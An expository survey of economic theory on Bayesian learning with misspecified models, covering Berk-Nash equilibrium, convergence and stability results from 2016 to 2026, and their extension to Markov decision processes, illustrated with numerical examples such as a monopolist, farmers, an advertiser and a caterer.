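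Different beliefs can also persist together in a large population. In an online appendix to the 2016 paper, Esponda and Pouzo consider people who meet at random and learn only from their own encounters. Each person's strategy must be optimal given a belief that fits the data that strategy produces, but different people may use different strategies. A population in which some monopolists always charged 2 and others always charged 10 could not last, because each would learn from her own sales that she should switch. If they all pooled their records, however, one monopolist in 36 could always charge 10 and the rest could always charge 2, because the pooled data would make the two prices look equally profitable to all of them.

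### Players who look ahead

A player who cares about the future may accept a loss now in order to learn. Suppose the peasant's seed corn is worth 1 if he eats it, and he thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the ruler always takes the whole harvest and a 0.2 probability that the ruler always leaves him 3. Planting is worth only 0.6 to him this year, so a myopic peasant never plants. But planting once would show him which kind of ruler he has. He would lose 0.4 on average this year and would have a one-in-five chance of gaining 2 in every later year. If he values each year's payoff at more than half the previous year's, the expected gain exceeds the loss.

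Patient players may therefore abandon behaviour that myopic players would continue. But Esponda and Pouzo proved that in a weakly identified game, if patient players' behaviour settles, it still settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which every action maximises the current payoff.

A player whose play has settled eventually has nothing more to learn from what she is doing. All the hypotheses she still believes make the same predictions about the actions she takes, so she doesn't expect the results to change her belief. Some other action might teach her something, and because she could always ignore what she learned, she expects her future payoffs to be at least as high after that action as after her present one. If she still prefers her present action, it must have the higher expected payoff today.

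This reasoning fails without weak identification. The observer who thinks a fair coin lands heads with probability either 0.25 or 0.75 always expects more tosses to settle the question, but they never do. A patient player with a model like this could keep experimenting indefinitely to gain information, so her behaviour need not maximise her current payoff.

### Can play reach an equilibrium?

These theorems identify where play could settle if it converges, but they don't imply that it will converge. Play can fail to converge even when players have correct models. J. S. Jordan showed in 1993 that this can happen from a wide range of starting points when players are learning a mixed Nash equilibrium.

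Esponda and Pouzo proved a partial converse. If a game with random bonuses is weakly identified at an equilibrium, then there are initial beliefs, with some weight on every region of the parameter set, and a way of playing that together lead to that equilibrium with probability one. The players are myopic, and their choices may fall short of the best available payoff by an amount that shrinks to zero over time.

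The construction adapts an idea of Fudenberg and Kreps. Players start with their equilibrium strategies and abandon them only if the evidence suggests that keeping them would be a larger mistake than permitted. At first, the permitted mistake is so large that no evidence could make the players switch. Equilibrium play then generates data that support the equilibrium beliefs. The proof gives each player an initial belief with the right relative weights within her best-fit set, and weak identification ensures that the data never change those weights. The permitted mistake shrinks slowly enough that the strategies remain nearly optimal throughout. Without weak identification, beliefs could keep shifting within the best-fit set, and the strategies might not stay nearly optimal.

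This is weak evidence that learning would lead to any particular equilibrium, because the early mistakes can be large. The theorem even covers the equilibrium in which two drivers who meet repeatedly each choose a side of the road more or less at random. If the bonuses were small and the drivers made no mistakes, they would stop choosing at random as soon as one side became slightly more common.

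Proving that play converges without such mistakes takes more specific assumptions. In the same online appendix, Esponda and Pouzo proved convergence for a monopolist who receives random bonuses, is certain that the intercept is 40 and learns only the slope. Whenever she charges one price too often, her belief shifts in favour of the other. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) shows that, under some conditions, the action frequencies of any myopic Bayesian learner with two actions converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium with probability one.

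## Whether play settles at all: results from 2017 to 2026

The 2016 theorems show that if play settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But play may never settle, as with the monopolist's prices. Since 2017, economists have found more general conditions under which learning leads to an equilibrium or fails to. Some economists track the learner's actions, others track how often she takes each action, and others track her belief. Unlike the 2016 proofs, most of these results don't need random bonuses or permitted mistakes.

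### When one action lasts

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, found that a learner can never settle into playing certain Berk-Nash equilibria in every period. The result covers both myopic and patient learners with finitely many actions and outcomes. A Berk-Nash equilibrium action need only be optimal under one best-fitting belief, but when several hypotheses fit equally well, the learner's belief doesn't stay fixed.

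The lecture slides *Esponda and Pouzo [2016]: Berk-Nash equilibrium* give a simple example of such a tie. An urn holds four white balls, one red and one blue. A player who watches repeated draws is certain that no colour makes up more than half of the six balls. Two compositions tie for the best fit to the draws. One has three white balls, two red and one blue, and the other has three white, one red and two blue.

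Now suppose she must bet on red or blue before each draw, and wins the same prize for a correct guess of either colour. Always betting on red is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because it is optimal if she believes there are two red balls. But each red draw doubles the odds she gives to two red balls, and each blue draw halves them. Red and blue come up equally often, so the log odds follow a random walk without drift. Eventually she thinks blue is more likely and changes her bet, and she keeps switching between the two colours forever.

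The same thing happens whenever the best-fitting hypotheses predict different results for the action she takes. After t observations, the frequencies in her data typically differ from the true probabilities by about 1/√t. Her log odds add up t observations, so chance alone moves them by about √t in one direction or another. This makes her nearly certain of each tied hypothesis in turn, infinitely often. An action can therefore last only if it is optimal under each of the tied predictions. Fudenberg and colleagues call such an action a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. Hypotheses that predict the same results for the action count as one, because observing those results doesn't change the odds between them, and the action need only be optimal under some belief over them.

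If a problem has no uniform equilibrium, no action can last. This is true of the bets on red and blue and of the monopolist, who has no equilibrium with a single price.

If the player could also bet on white, she would eventually do so every time. White makes up half the balls in both best-fitting compositions, so it is her only best bet however she divides her belief between them. An action that is the only best choice under every best-fitting belief is a uniformly strict Berk-Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that these are exactly the uniformly stable actions, meaning that play converges to them with probability as close to one as desired, provided the learner's initial belief is close enough to the best-fit set.

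The proof that such actions are stable starts with a player whose belief is near the best-fit set. To her, the action looks better than every other by at least some fixed amount, and the expected benefit of experimenting is too small to make up the difference. Taking the action produces data that draw her belief back towards the best-fit set. An unlucky run of data could still push her belief far enough away to change her action, but this is less likely the closer she starts to the set.

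Several actions can be stable in the same problem. Suppose a negotiator can be friendly or tough. If she is friendly, 10 per cent of her counterparts turn hostile, and if she is tough, 40 per cent do, but she thinks her behaviour has no effect on the share. Being friendly is better if the share is below 25 per cent, and being tough is better if it is above. A friendly negotiator concludes that the share is 10 per cent and stays friendly, while a tough one concludes that it is 40 per cent and stays tough.

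Her starting belief and luck determine which of these she ends up with. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if a learner thinks her actions don't affect outcomes, every uniformly strict equilibrium has a positive probability of being where she settles, as long as her starting belief gives some weight to every region of her parameter set. An early run of hostile counterparts could make even an optimistic negotiator permanently tough. Fudenberg and colleagues proved the same for sufficiently patient learners who think the results of one action reveal nothing about the others.

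Neither theorem shows that play will settle with probability one, and the slides list conditions for this as missing from the approach. Even when the only equilibrium is uniformly strict, Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which learning has no chance of reaching it from some starting beliefs.

### When only the shares of actions settle

The monopolist's prices never settle, but the share of periods in which she charges each price might. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* provides a way to find out for any myopic learner with finitely many actions. Let σₜ be the shares of her actions over the first t periods. After one more period they become

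σₜ₊₁ = σₜ + (eₜ₊₁ − σₜ) ÷ (t + 1)

where eₜ₊₁ is 1 for the action she has just taken and 0 for the others. That action depends on her belief, which in the long run depends almost entirely on σₜ. The current shares therefore largely determine how the shares will change.

Each new period changes the shares less than the one before, so *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* uses a slower clock, on which period t lasts 1/t. The time τ on this clock is roughly the logarithm of the number of periods. The shares then approximately follow the rule

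dσ/dτ ∈ B(σ) − σ

where B(σ) contains every mixture of actions that are optimal under some belief over the best-fit set Θ(σ). In other words, the shares move straight towards whatever the learner currently wants to do. This is a differential inclusion and not an ordinary differential equation, because a learner who is indifferent between actions could go in several directions. The points where the shares can rest are the generalised Berk-Nash equilibria, in which each action may rest on its own belief.

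In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo apply the method to the monopolist. Let σ be the share of periods in which she charges the high price, 10. When σ is below 1/36, the high price looks better to her and σ rises at the rate 1 − σ; when σ is above 1/36, the low price looks better and σ falls at the rate σ, so σ moves to 1/36 wherever it starts.

Suppose she has charged 10 in each of the first 1,000 periods. She then charges 2 until the share of periods at the high price falls to 1/36, around period 36,000. If she had instead charged 2 for the first 35,000 periods, she would reach the same share after about 1,000 periods at 10. In both cases she then keeps switching, but each switch changes the share less. The share converges to 1/36 with probability one, and her average revenue converges to 66.67.

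The differential inclusion approximates the true shares only over a limited stretch of the slow clock, because small errors can add up and lead the shares elsewhere. For the monopolist, though, every path of the inclusion comes within any given distance of 1/36 by a time that doesn't depend on where it starts, and then stays that close. The proof can therefore restart the approximation after each stretch, which keeps the errors from building up.

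The shares of past moves can also cycle, as in this version of an example from *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. A woman plays rock, paper, scissors against a machine that secretly copies her move, so every round is a draw. She thinks the machine chooses at random with fixed probabilities, and she tries to learn them. She would gain 1 from a win and lose 2 from a loss. The probabilities that best fit her data are the shares of her own past moves. If she has mostly played rock, she concludes that the machine usually plays rock and switches to paper. Later she switches to scissors, and then back to rock.

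If she had played each move a third of the time, all three would look equally good, so equal shares are an equilibrium. But one more round of any move breaks the tie, and the shares then move away from the equilibrium. Eventually, each run of the same move lasts about as long as all the earlier rounds together, so the runs double in length each time. When a run ends, the move she has just been playing has a share of 4/7, the one before it 2/7 and the remaining one 1/7. Because the moves keep trading places, the shares never converge.

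Such cycles can't occur when the model has a single parameter θ between two limits, each mixture of actions has one best-fitting value of θ, and only finitely many values can occur in equilibrium. As the mixture changes, the best-fitting value moves along a line, so it could cycle only by passing back through the same points in the opposite direction. But its direction at each point is fixed, except where the learner is indifferent, so θ must converge to an equilibrium value.

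Suppose results average 0 after action A and 1 after action B, but the learner thinks they average θ whatever she does. The best-fitting θ is the share of the time she takes B. If she prefers B when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and A otherwise, the equilibrium values are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3 she takes B and θ rises, and elsewhere she takes A and θ falls, so θ ends up at 0 or 2/3. It doesn't settle at 1/3 because once chance moves it to either side, it keeps moving away.

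With more parameters and many actions, the differential inclusion can be hard to solve. The approximation also can't rule out play settling on an unstable equilibrium, because a path that starts exactly there may stay there. Ruling this out takes a separate argument, such as the one for the rock, paper, scissors player, whose next move always disturbs the balance.

### When beliefs settle

The usual proof that beliefs converge relies on martingales. It fails for a learner with a misspecified model because the martingale property holds only under her own model. In 2023 Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii found a way to repair the proof, which Esponda and Pouzo explain in their chapter.

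Suppose the earlier observer of a fair coin weighs only two possible chances of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. The odds in favour of 0.3 go to zero because 0.6 fits better, but they don't fall on average. A head multiplies them by 0.5 and a tail by 1.75, which averages to 1.125. This average is misleading because a few unlikely runs of tails would make the odds enormous.

Taking a root of the odds reduces the weight of these runs. A head multiplies the fourth root by 0.841 and a tail multiplies it by 1.150, which average 0.996. The fourth root therefore falls on average, whatever has happened before, which makes it a supermartingale. A supermartingale that can't be negative must converge. The average uses the true probabilities, so the result holds for the actual coin.

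Frick, Iijima and Ishii compare two hypotheses θ and θ′ in this way. For an action a and a positive number q, θ dominates θ′ if

Σ Q(y | a) [Qθ′(y | a) ÷ Qθ(y | a)]^q ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the possible consequences y. If θ has a smaller KL divergence than θ′ at this action, some small enough q satisfies the condition. The learner's action changes with her belief, so they require the condition to hold strictly, with a single q, for every action she would take while she is almost certain of θ. Certainty in θ is then locally stable. If instead some other hypothesis strictly dominates θ for all these actions, certainty in θ is unstable.

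The supermartingale also limits the chance of a reversal. Suppose the odds in favour of 0.3 start at 1 to 10,000, so that their fourth root is 1/10. The odds become even only if this root grows tenfold, and a non-negative supermartingale has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever doing that.

The method is most useful when comparing fit at the equilibrium itself is uninformative. In the slow-learning example, a woman wants to find out her ability θ, which is 0.2. She considers only 0.2 and 0.4 possible. In each period she chooses how much effort a to put into a test, which she passes with probability aθ plus a base rate. She makes less effort the more certain she is of her ability, and none if she is completely certain. The true base rate is 0.31, but she thinks it is 0.30.

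| Effort | True chance of passing | Chance if ability is 0.2 | Chance if ability is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.310 | 0.320 |
| 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.304 |

At full effort the true ability fits far better. At an effort of 0.05 the wrong ability fits perfectly, and at any lower positive effort it still fits better than the true one. She passes slightly more often than she expects, and a higher ability explains a little of the difference.

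Suppose she becomes almost certain that her ability is 0.2, the true value. She then makes so little effort that her results favour 0.4, and her belief moves away from the truth. If she becomes almost certain of 0.4, she makes just as little effort and her results again favour 0.4, so this belief is stable and she ends up believing the wrong value. Certainty in either value is a Berk-Nash equilibrium belief, because the test reveals nothing about ability when she makes no effort, so both values fit equally well.

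A smaller mistake doesn't help her. If she thought the base rate was 0.309, the wrong ability would fit better than the true one only at efforts of about 0.01 or less, but her effort falls below that whenever she becomes certain enough. With no mistake, she would learn the truth. Frick, Iijima and Ishii found the same pattern when the learner considers more than two values. Her belief converges to the highest one, whatever the true value is.

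Their theorems allow a continuum of actions, unlike those of Fudenberg and colleagues, but they mostly require a finite set of hypotheses. They also require that a learner who is nearly certain changes her action only slightly when her belief changes slightly.

### Bounds on long-run play

Frick, Iijima and Ishii also proved that if actions vary continuously with beliefs everywhere, beliefs converge to the set of hypotheses left after repeatedly eliminating those that fit worse than others. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (2025), Esponda and Pouzo apply a similar idea to actions without requiring continuity.

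For any set A of a single learner's actions, Γ(A) contains every action that is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in A. The Berk-Nash rationalizable actions are those that remain if we start with all her actions and repeatedly discard any that are outside Γ of the current set. They form the largest set in which every action is justified by data that the set itself can produce. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, with probability one, every action she takes or approaches infinitely often belongs to this set, whether or not her behaviour converges.

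The overconfident worker, for example, chooses an effort equal to the return he expects, and the best-fitting return at effort e is (1 + e) ÷ (2 + e). Suppose he can choose any effort from 0 to 10. Whatever mixture of efforts he has made, the return that best fits his results lies between the values for the lowest and highest of them, and therefore between 1/2 and 11/12. He will eventually choose only efforts in or very close to this range, so the same calculation can be repeated from there.

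| Round | Lowest remaining effort | Highest remaining effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.624 |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.619 |

Only the equilibrium effort of 0.618 survives every round, so he must converge to it however he starts.

Heidhues and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that overconfident learners like him converge to their single equilibrium, even if they plan ahead. The proof uses a contraction argument, in which each round of learning narrows the range of possible beliefs, as in the table. It depends on special features of such problems. For example, a person who believes in a higher return always sees more reason to increase effort.

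When several actions survive, the method gives only bounds. Both of the monopolist's prices survive, because each is optimal given the data that the other produces, so rationalizability doesn't determine how often she charges each one. But the method applies to games with several players as well as to single learners. If the players have correct models, it is at least as strict as ordinary rationalizability, which repeatedly discards actions that aren't a best response to any belief about the others' remaining actions. In two-player games with correct models, Esponda and Pouzo's concept is equivalent to the ordinary one.

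Overconfidence doesn't always lead to a single equilibrium. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) studies a society that is certain of a wrong value for a worker's average ability and tries to learn how productive her effort is. An evaluator decides how closely to assess her. Closer assessment makes her results a better signal of ability, so employers reward good results more and she works harder.

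If society underestimates her ability, her results are better than expected, and society overestimates how much her effort contributes. The evaluator then assesses her more closely and she works harder. Her effort then accounts for more of her results, so the error shrinks, and there is only one equilibrium. If society overestimates her ability, it concludes from her disappointing results that her effort achieves little. The evaluator then assesses her less closely, she works less, and her results reinforce that belief.

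For a numerical case, suppose effort costs her half its square, her true productivity is 1, and society thinks it is β. The evaluator then chooses an assessment intensity of β²/2, her effort equals this intensity, and society thinks that her effort contributes β² times as much as it really does. If society overestimates her ability by 0.08, the best-fitting belief satisfies

β² = 1 − 0.16 ÷ β²

which has the solutions 0.89 and 0.45. From any belief above 0.45, society moves to 0.89. From any belief below it, the estimate falls to the lowest productivity that society considers possible. If the error about ability were only 0.02, the same collapse would still happen from any belief below 0.20.

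The value 0.45 is an unstable equilibrium. Echenique and Li proved that society's belief converges with probability one to a stable equilibrium, and that each stable equilibrium has a positive probability of being the limit. Anything that reduces assessment raises the unstable value of β but lowers society's actual belief, so an economist who predicted a policy's effects from the unstable equilibrium could get their direction wrong.

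### Which of several perfect explanations wins

Fudenberg and colleagues group together hypotheses that make the same predictions about the action taken, and leave open which of them the learner believes. This matters because these hypotheses can make different predictions about other actions. With a continuum of hypotheses, Bayes' rule determines which of them the learner comes to believe. In Jin's example, a worker whose career has stalled comes to blame her ability rather than her circumstances.

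After t observations, a hypothesis still fits almost as well as the best one if its KL divergence is no more than about 1/t. The divergence grows with the square of the distance from a perfect fit, so a parameter must be within about 1/√t of the right value. Blaming herself requires only q to be that close to zero, and the share of her starting belief that meets this condition is proportional to 1/√t. Blaming her circumstances requires both q and c to be that close to particular values, so the share is proportional to 1/t. The odds that she blames herself therefore grow in proportion to √t, which makes them ten times as high with a hundred times as much data.

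The exponents in these shares, 1/2 and 1, are called local learning coefficients. Jin proved that belief concentrates on the explanations with the smallest coefficient. An explanation's coefficient is higher if it requires more coincidences, as when both q and c must take particular values, and lower if the coincidences need to hold only roughly. For example, if the divergence grew with the sixth power of the distance, each coincidence would add 1/6 to the coefficient instead of 1/2. Belief would then favor an explanation with two such coincidences, whose coefficient is 1/3, over one with a single strict coincidence, whose coefficient is 1/2. Bayes' rule therefore favors simple explanations even though the learner has no preference for them.

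Jin calls an action a singular equilibrium if it is optimal under a belief in these favoured explanations. Every action that lasts must be a singular equilibrium, even if the learner is patient. The worker would eventually give up an action that makes sense only if her circumstances are to blame, even though it could be a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Jin also extends the stability theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues. In the extended version, play converges to an action from every starting belief that favours its selected explanations if and only if the action is strictly optimal under all beliefs in those explanations.

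A singular equilibrium may not exist. Each action may produce data that favour an explanation under which another action looks better, and the learner then keeps switching forever, as the monopolist does. The monopolist switches because the best-fitting predictions change with her price, which can happen only if her model is misspecified. In Jin's cycles, the predictions can stay correct while the explanation behind them changes, so even a learner with a correct model can keep switching. This happens to such a learner only in exceptional cases, to which her starting belief assigns probability zero.

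### Experimenting forever, or too little

A patient learner may keep experimenting where a myopic one would settle down. In 2017 Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Strack studied this in a continuous-time model where the learner considers only two hypotheses. According to Esponda and Pouzo's summary of the result, a patient learner can keep seeing a benefit from experimenting, so her actions never converge.

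The farmer in the earlier example thinks her climate is either wet or dry. In a wet climate, rice succeeds in three years out of four and sorghum in one, and in a dry climate the reverse is true. If she is myopic and thinks both climates are equally likely, she expects a payoff of 5 from rice or sorghum and 5.5 from maize, so she plants maize forever.

A patient farmer with the same belief would lose 0.5 by planting rice for one year, but she would learn something about the climate. A success would raise her probability of a wet climate to 0.75, and a failure would lower it to 0.25. Either way, she could plant the more suitable crop next year and expect to earn 6.25, which is 0.75 more than maize earns. The experiment is worthwhile if she values next year's income at more than two thirds of this year's.

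But the crops fail more often than the patient farmer expects in the climate she thinks more likely, so her belief always returns to even odds and she has the same reason to experiment again. She never plants maize and earns 4 a year on average, 1.5 less than the myopic farmer. Both farmers consider the same two hypotheses, and the patient farmer's experiments look worthwhile to her because she is confident that one of them is true.

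Learners with correct models tend to have the opposite problem. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider a decision maker who chooses a number x in each period and observes

y = α + βx + noise

She knows that the relation is a straight line and that the noise is normal with variance 1. Her starting belief about α and β is a normal distribution that gives weight to all values, including the true ones. To learn both, she only needs x to vary enough, but she chooses x herself, for its payoff.

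One of their examples is an advertiser who chooses x and earns her sales y minus x²/2, where sales average α + βx. If she is myopic, she does best to set x equal to her current estimate of β. Suppose α and β are both 10, so her best choice is 10, which earns her 60 on average. If she is almost certain that α is 26 and β is 8, she chooses 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90, which matches the true average of 10 + 10 × 8 = 90. Her choice and belief therefore form a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In another equilibrium, she believes that α is −14 and β is 12, chooses 12, and correctly expects average sales of 130. She earns 58 on average in both.

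If x were fixed, she could never tell these beliefs from the truth. Kaji and colleagues show why small changes in her belief don't keep moving x, which would reveal the slope. Her estimate of the slope changes only if her current x differs from the average of her past choices, and it changes in proportion to this gap. It also changes less the more precise it already is, where precision is one divided by the variance of her belief about the slope.

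If the precision is 10, a surprise of +1 in her sales multiplies the next gap by about 1.1, and a surprise of −1 multiplies it by about 0.9. One surprise of each kind leaves the gap at 0.99 of its former size, so it tends to shrink towards zero. Each period adds roughly the square of the gap to her precision, and these squares have a finite sum, so her estimate stops moving before it reaches the truth.

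The theorem covers any smooth rule for choosing x from current beliefs, provided the choice responds to changes in the estimated slope that leave the predicted outcome unchanged. For almost every true pair of α and β that meets these conditions, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one. If the player starts close enough to a wrong equilibrium with a sufficiently concentrated belief, she stays near it with a probability as close to one as desired.

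A rule that always sets x so that the predicted outcome equals a fixed target is an exception. It doesn't respond to such changes in the slope, and complete learning can be likely under it.

The advertiser has the same wrong beliefs as the overconfident learners whom Heidhues and colleagues studied, with α in place of ability. But those learners never doubt their ability, whereas she has a correct model and doubts everything, and chance determines which way she errs. Different early results can make one person overconfident and another underconfident, even if they have the same preferences and starting belief.

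Patience doesn't solve the problem. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), the same economists prove similar results for decision makers who experiment optimally, for every discount factor below one. (The discount factor is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.)

The advertiser example shows how large the obstacle is. Suppose the precision of her slope estimate has reached 100. Moving x by 0.1 from its best current value lowers her current payoff by 0.005 and adds about 0.01 to the precision. This reduces the variance of her estimate by about one millionth, which is worth about 0.0000005 in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.99, these gains total about 0.00005, a hundredth of the loss. At a precision of 1,000, the gains from the same experiment are a hundred times smaller.

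A rational decision maker can therefore choose a strategy that she knows will never reveal the truth, because she would lose more by removing the remaining error than she would gain. Kaji and colleagues restrict their analysis to a stable linear relation in which all the information comes from the decision maker's own choices. Competitors' actions, compulsory experiments or natural variation could supply the missing information.

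## Changing environments and the stationarity condition, from 2021

In the problems so far, the past affects each period only through what the players have learned. But many decisions also change the circumstances of later ones. What someone saves this year affects her wealth next year, and a firm that sells a product today may sell more tomorrow because its customers recommend it. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extended Berk-Nash equilibrium to such problems with a single decision maker.

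### Markov decision processes

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. In each period the player observes the current state s, such as her wealth, and chooses an action x. The next state s′ then occurs with probability Q(s′ | s, x), and she receives a payoff π(s, x, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

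An action can now be worth taking because of the state it leads to. Let V(s) be the most the player can expect to earn from state s onwards, and let δ be her discount factor. Then

V(s) = max Σ Q(s′ | s, x) [π(s, x, s′) + δV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum is over the actions x. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. With finitely many states and actions it has exactly one solution, and an action is optimal in state s if it attains the maximum there.

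Esponda and Pouzo's player knows the possible states, the actions and the payoffs, but not the transition probabilities Q. Her subjective model is a set of hypotheses Qθ(s′ | s, x) about these probabilities.

### The 2021 definition

The 2016 definition describes an equilibrium by the players' strategies. In a changing environment a strategy isn't enough, because the player's data also depend on how often she is in each state. The 2021 definition therefore uses an occupancy measure m(s, x), the long-run share of time in which the state is s and she takes action x. It is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ such that

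- whenever m(s, x) is positive, x is optimal in state s for someone who replaces Q in the Bellman equation with the average of the hypotheses Qθ, weighted by μ,
- μ gives probability one to the parameters θ that minimise Σ m(s, x) KL(Q(· | s, x) ‖ Qθ(· | s, x)), and
- m satisfies the stationarity condition.

The stationarity condition is

m(s′) = Σ Q(s′ | s, x) m(s, x) for every state s′

where m(s′) is the total share of time in state s′ and the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The left side is how often the player is in s′, and the right side is how often she moves into it or stays there. If the two differed, the shares would still be changing. The condition uses the true probabilities, so her mistakes don't affect it directly. They matter only through the actions she chooses.

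The definition describes only the long run, so it does not include her starting state. If nothing depends on the current state, the definition reduces to the 2016 one for a single player.

### Two states and no choice

Suppose a caterer's events either succeed or fail. After a success, word of mouth helps her, and the next event succeeds with probability 0.9. After a failure, the probability is 0.2. She overlooks the effect of the previous event and thinks every event succeeds with the same probability θ, which she tries to learn. For now, assume she has no decisions to make.

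If g is the share of events that succeed, stationarity requires

g = 0.9g + 0.2(1 − g)

so 0.3g = 0.2 and g = 2/3. Her successes come in runs of ten on average and her failures in runs of five, which gives the same share. The best-fitting θ is the average of the two true probabilities, weighted by how often each applies:

θ = 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 2/3

She is right about how often she succeeds overall, but too pessimistic after every success and too optimistic after every failure.

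Without the stationarity condition, the definition would allow any g from 0 to 1. The best-fitting θ would be 0.2 + 0.7g, so the definition would also allow any belief from 0.2 to 0.9. But most of these shares could not last. If half of her events had succeeded, 55 per cent of the next ones would, and the share would keep rising towards 2/3.

### Adding a choice of effort

These numbers fit an effort task that Esponda and Pouzo use to show how to find an equilibrium. The caterer can now make an extra effort, which costs her c and guarantees success. A success is worth 1 and a failure is worth nothing. If c is between 0.1 and 0.8, a caterer who understood word of mouth would make the extra effort after a failure but not after a success, however much she cared about the future.

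The mistaken caterer sees no reason to treat the two cases differently. She compares θ, her estimate of the chance of success with ordinary effort, with the 1 − c that extra effort earns. Suppose she makes only an ordinary effort at a share ℓ of events, whatever happened at the previous one. Stationarity then gives the share of successes, and this in turn gives the best-fitting belief:

g = (1 − 0.8ℓ) ÷ (1 − 0.7ℓ)

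θ = (0.9 − 0.7ℓ) ÷ (1 − 0.7ℓ)

Let c be 0.2, so that extra effort earns 0.8. If she never made the extra effort, she would estimate θ at 2/3 and start making it. If she almost always made it, nearly all her events would succeed, so her rare ordinary efforts would follow successes and succeed 90 per cent of the time. She would then conclude that extra effort was unnecessary. The two options look equally good to her only when θ = 0.8, which gives ℓ = 5/7.

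| Cost of extra effort | Share of events with ordinary effort | Share of successes | Belief θ | Her average payoff | Payoff with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Like the monopolist, she has to mix even though she has no opponent. In the first three rows, she earns exactly what she would by always making the extra effort. She makes the effort often enough to do well, but often at the wrong time.

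Esponda and Pouzo impose two restrictions to get a single equilibrium. The player's effort must not depend on the last result, which she thinks is irrelevant, and her belief about ordinary effort must be the one she would form if she occasionally slipped into it. Without the second restriction, she could always make the extra effort and believe anything about what would happen if she didn't.

### Saving, producing and looking for work

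In another of their examples, a woman decides each year how much of her wealth to save. Consuming an amount C gives her a payoff of z log C, where z measures how much she wants to consume that year. If she saves x, the log of next year's wealth is

constant + β log x + γz + noise

so years in which she wants to consume more are also years in which savings grow faster, if γ is positive. She knows nothing of this link and estimates β from her records as if the growth of her savings were unrelated to z. She saves a smaller share of her wealth when z is high, and those are the years with good returns. Her records therefore make saving look less productive than it is, and Esponda and Pouzo proved that she saves too little. If γ were negative, she would save too much.

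Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 1, δ is 0.9, the variance of the noise is 1, and z is 1 or 3 with equal probability. With a correct model she would save 62 per cent of her wealth when z is 1 and 35 per cent when it is 3. If she fitted her wrong model to records from this policy, she would estimate β at 0.38. She would then save less, and the two saving rates would differ by a larger factor, which would increase the bias. In equilibrium she estimates β at 0.35 and saves 48 and 23 per cent. Stationarity affects the estimate through her wealth, because the more her wealth varies from year to year, the less her changing saving rate distorts the estimate.

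The third example concerns a producer who understands how her circumstances change but has the wrong formula for her costs. She earns z log x from an input x, where z is her productivity that day. The true cost is x² times a random shock that averages 1/2, but she thinks it is x times a random shock. She assumes this shock follows an exponential distribution, so her best-fitting cost per unit is the average of cost divided by input over all days.

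Suppose z is 0.5 on half of days and 3.5 on the other half. She ends up believing that a unit costs 1 and uses inputs of 0.5 and 3.5, when the right amounts are 0.71 and 1.87. If only a sixth of days were productive, the right amounts would stay the same, but she would have fewer expensive days in her records. She would then estimate the unit cost at 0.71 and use inputs of 0.71 and 4.95. Her choice on a given day depends on how common other kinds of days are, and an economist could look for this pattern in data.

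*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, considers a worker who doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new offers are scarce. For example, employers might fire 2 per cent of workers in good times and 18 per cent in bad times, while 80 per cent of the unemployed get an offer in good times and 40 per cent in bad times. If good and bad times are equally common, a worker who has just turned down a job has a 60 per cent chance of another offer, but one who has just lost her job has only a 44 per cent chance. The worker averages the two kinds of experience, so she underestimates her chances after turning down a job and accepts wages that are too low.

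### When learning leads to these equilibria

As in 2016, Esponda and Pouzo asked where a Bayesian learner's behaviour can settle. If the shares of time she spends in each state-action pair converge to m, her belief concentrates on the best-fit set, by much the same argument as before. The limiting shares also satisfy the stationarity condition, because over many periods the frequency of a state must match the average probability of moving into it.

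Optimality is the difficult part. A real learner plans ahead knowing that her belief may change, while the definition has her plan as if it never will. Esponda and Pouzo proved that m is nevertheless an equilibrium if the problem is weakly identified and meets at least one of these conditions:

- She thinks that the current state affects neither her payoffs nor the next state, as the caterer does.
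- The problem is strongly identified, so that in the long run she has nothing left to learn. This is true of the saver, as long as she saves something.
- She spends a positive share of time in every state, and her strategy converges as well as the shares.

In static problems, weak identification was enough, because a player never expects to lose by learning something. In a changing environment, an action can reveal information and move the player to a new state at the same time, and the information may show that the new state is worthless.

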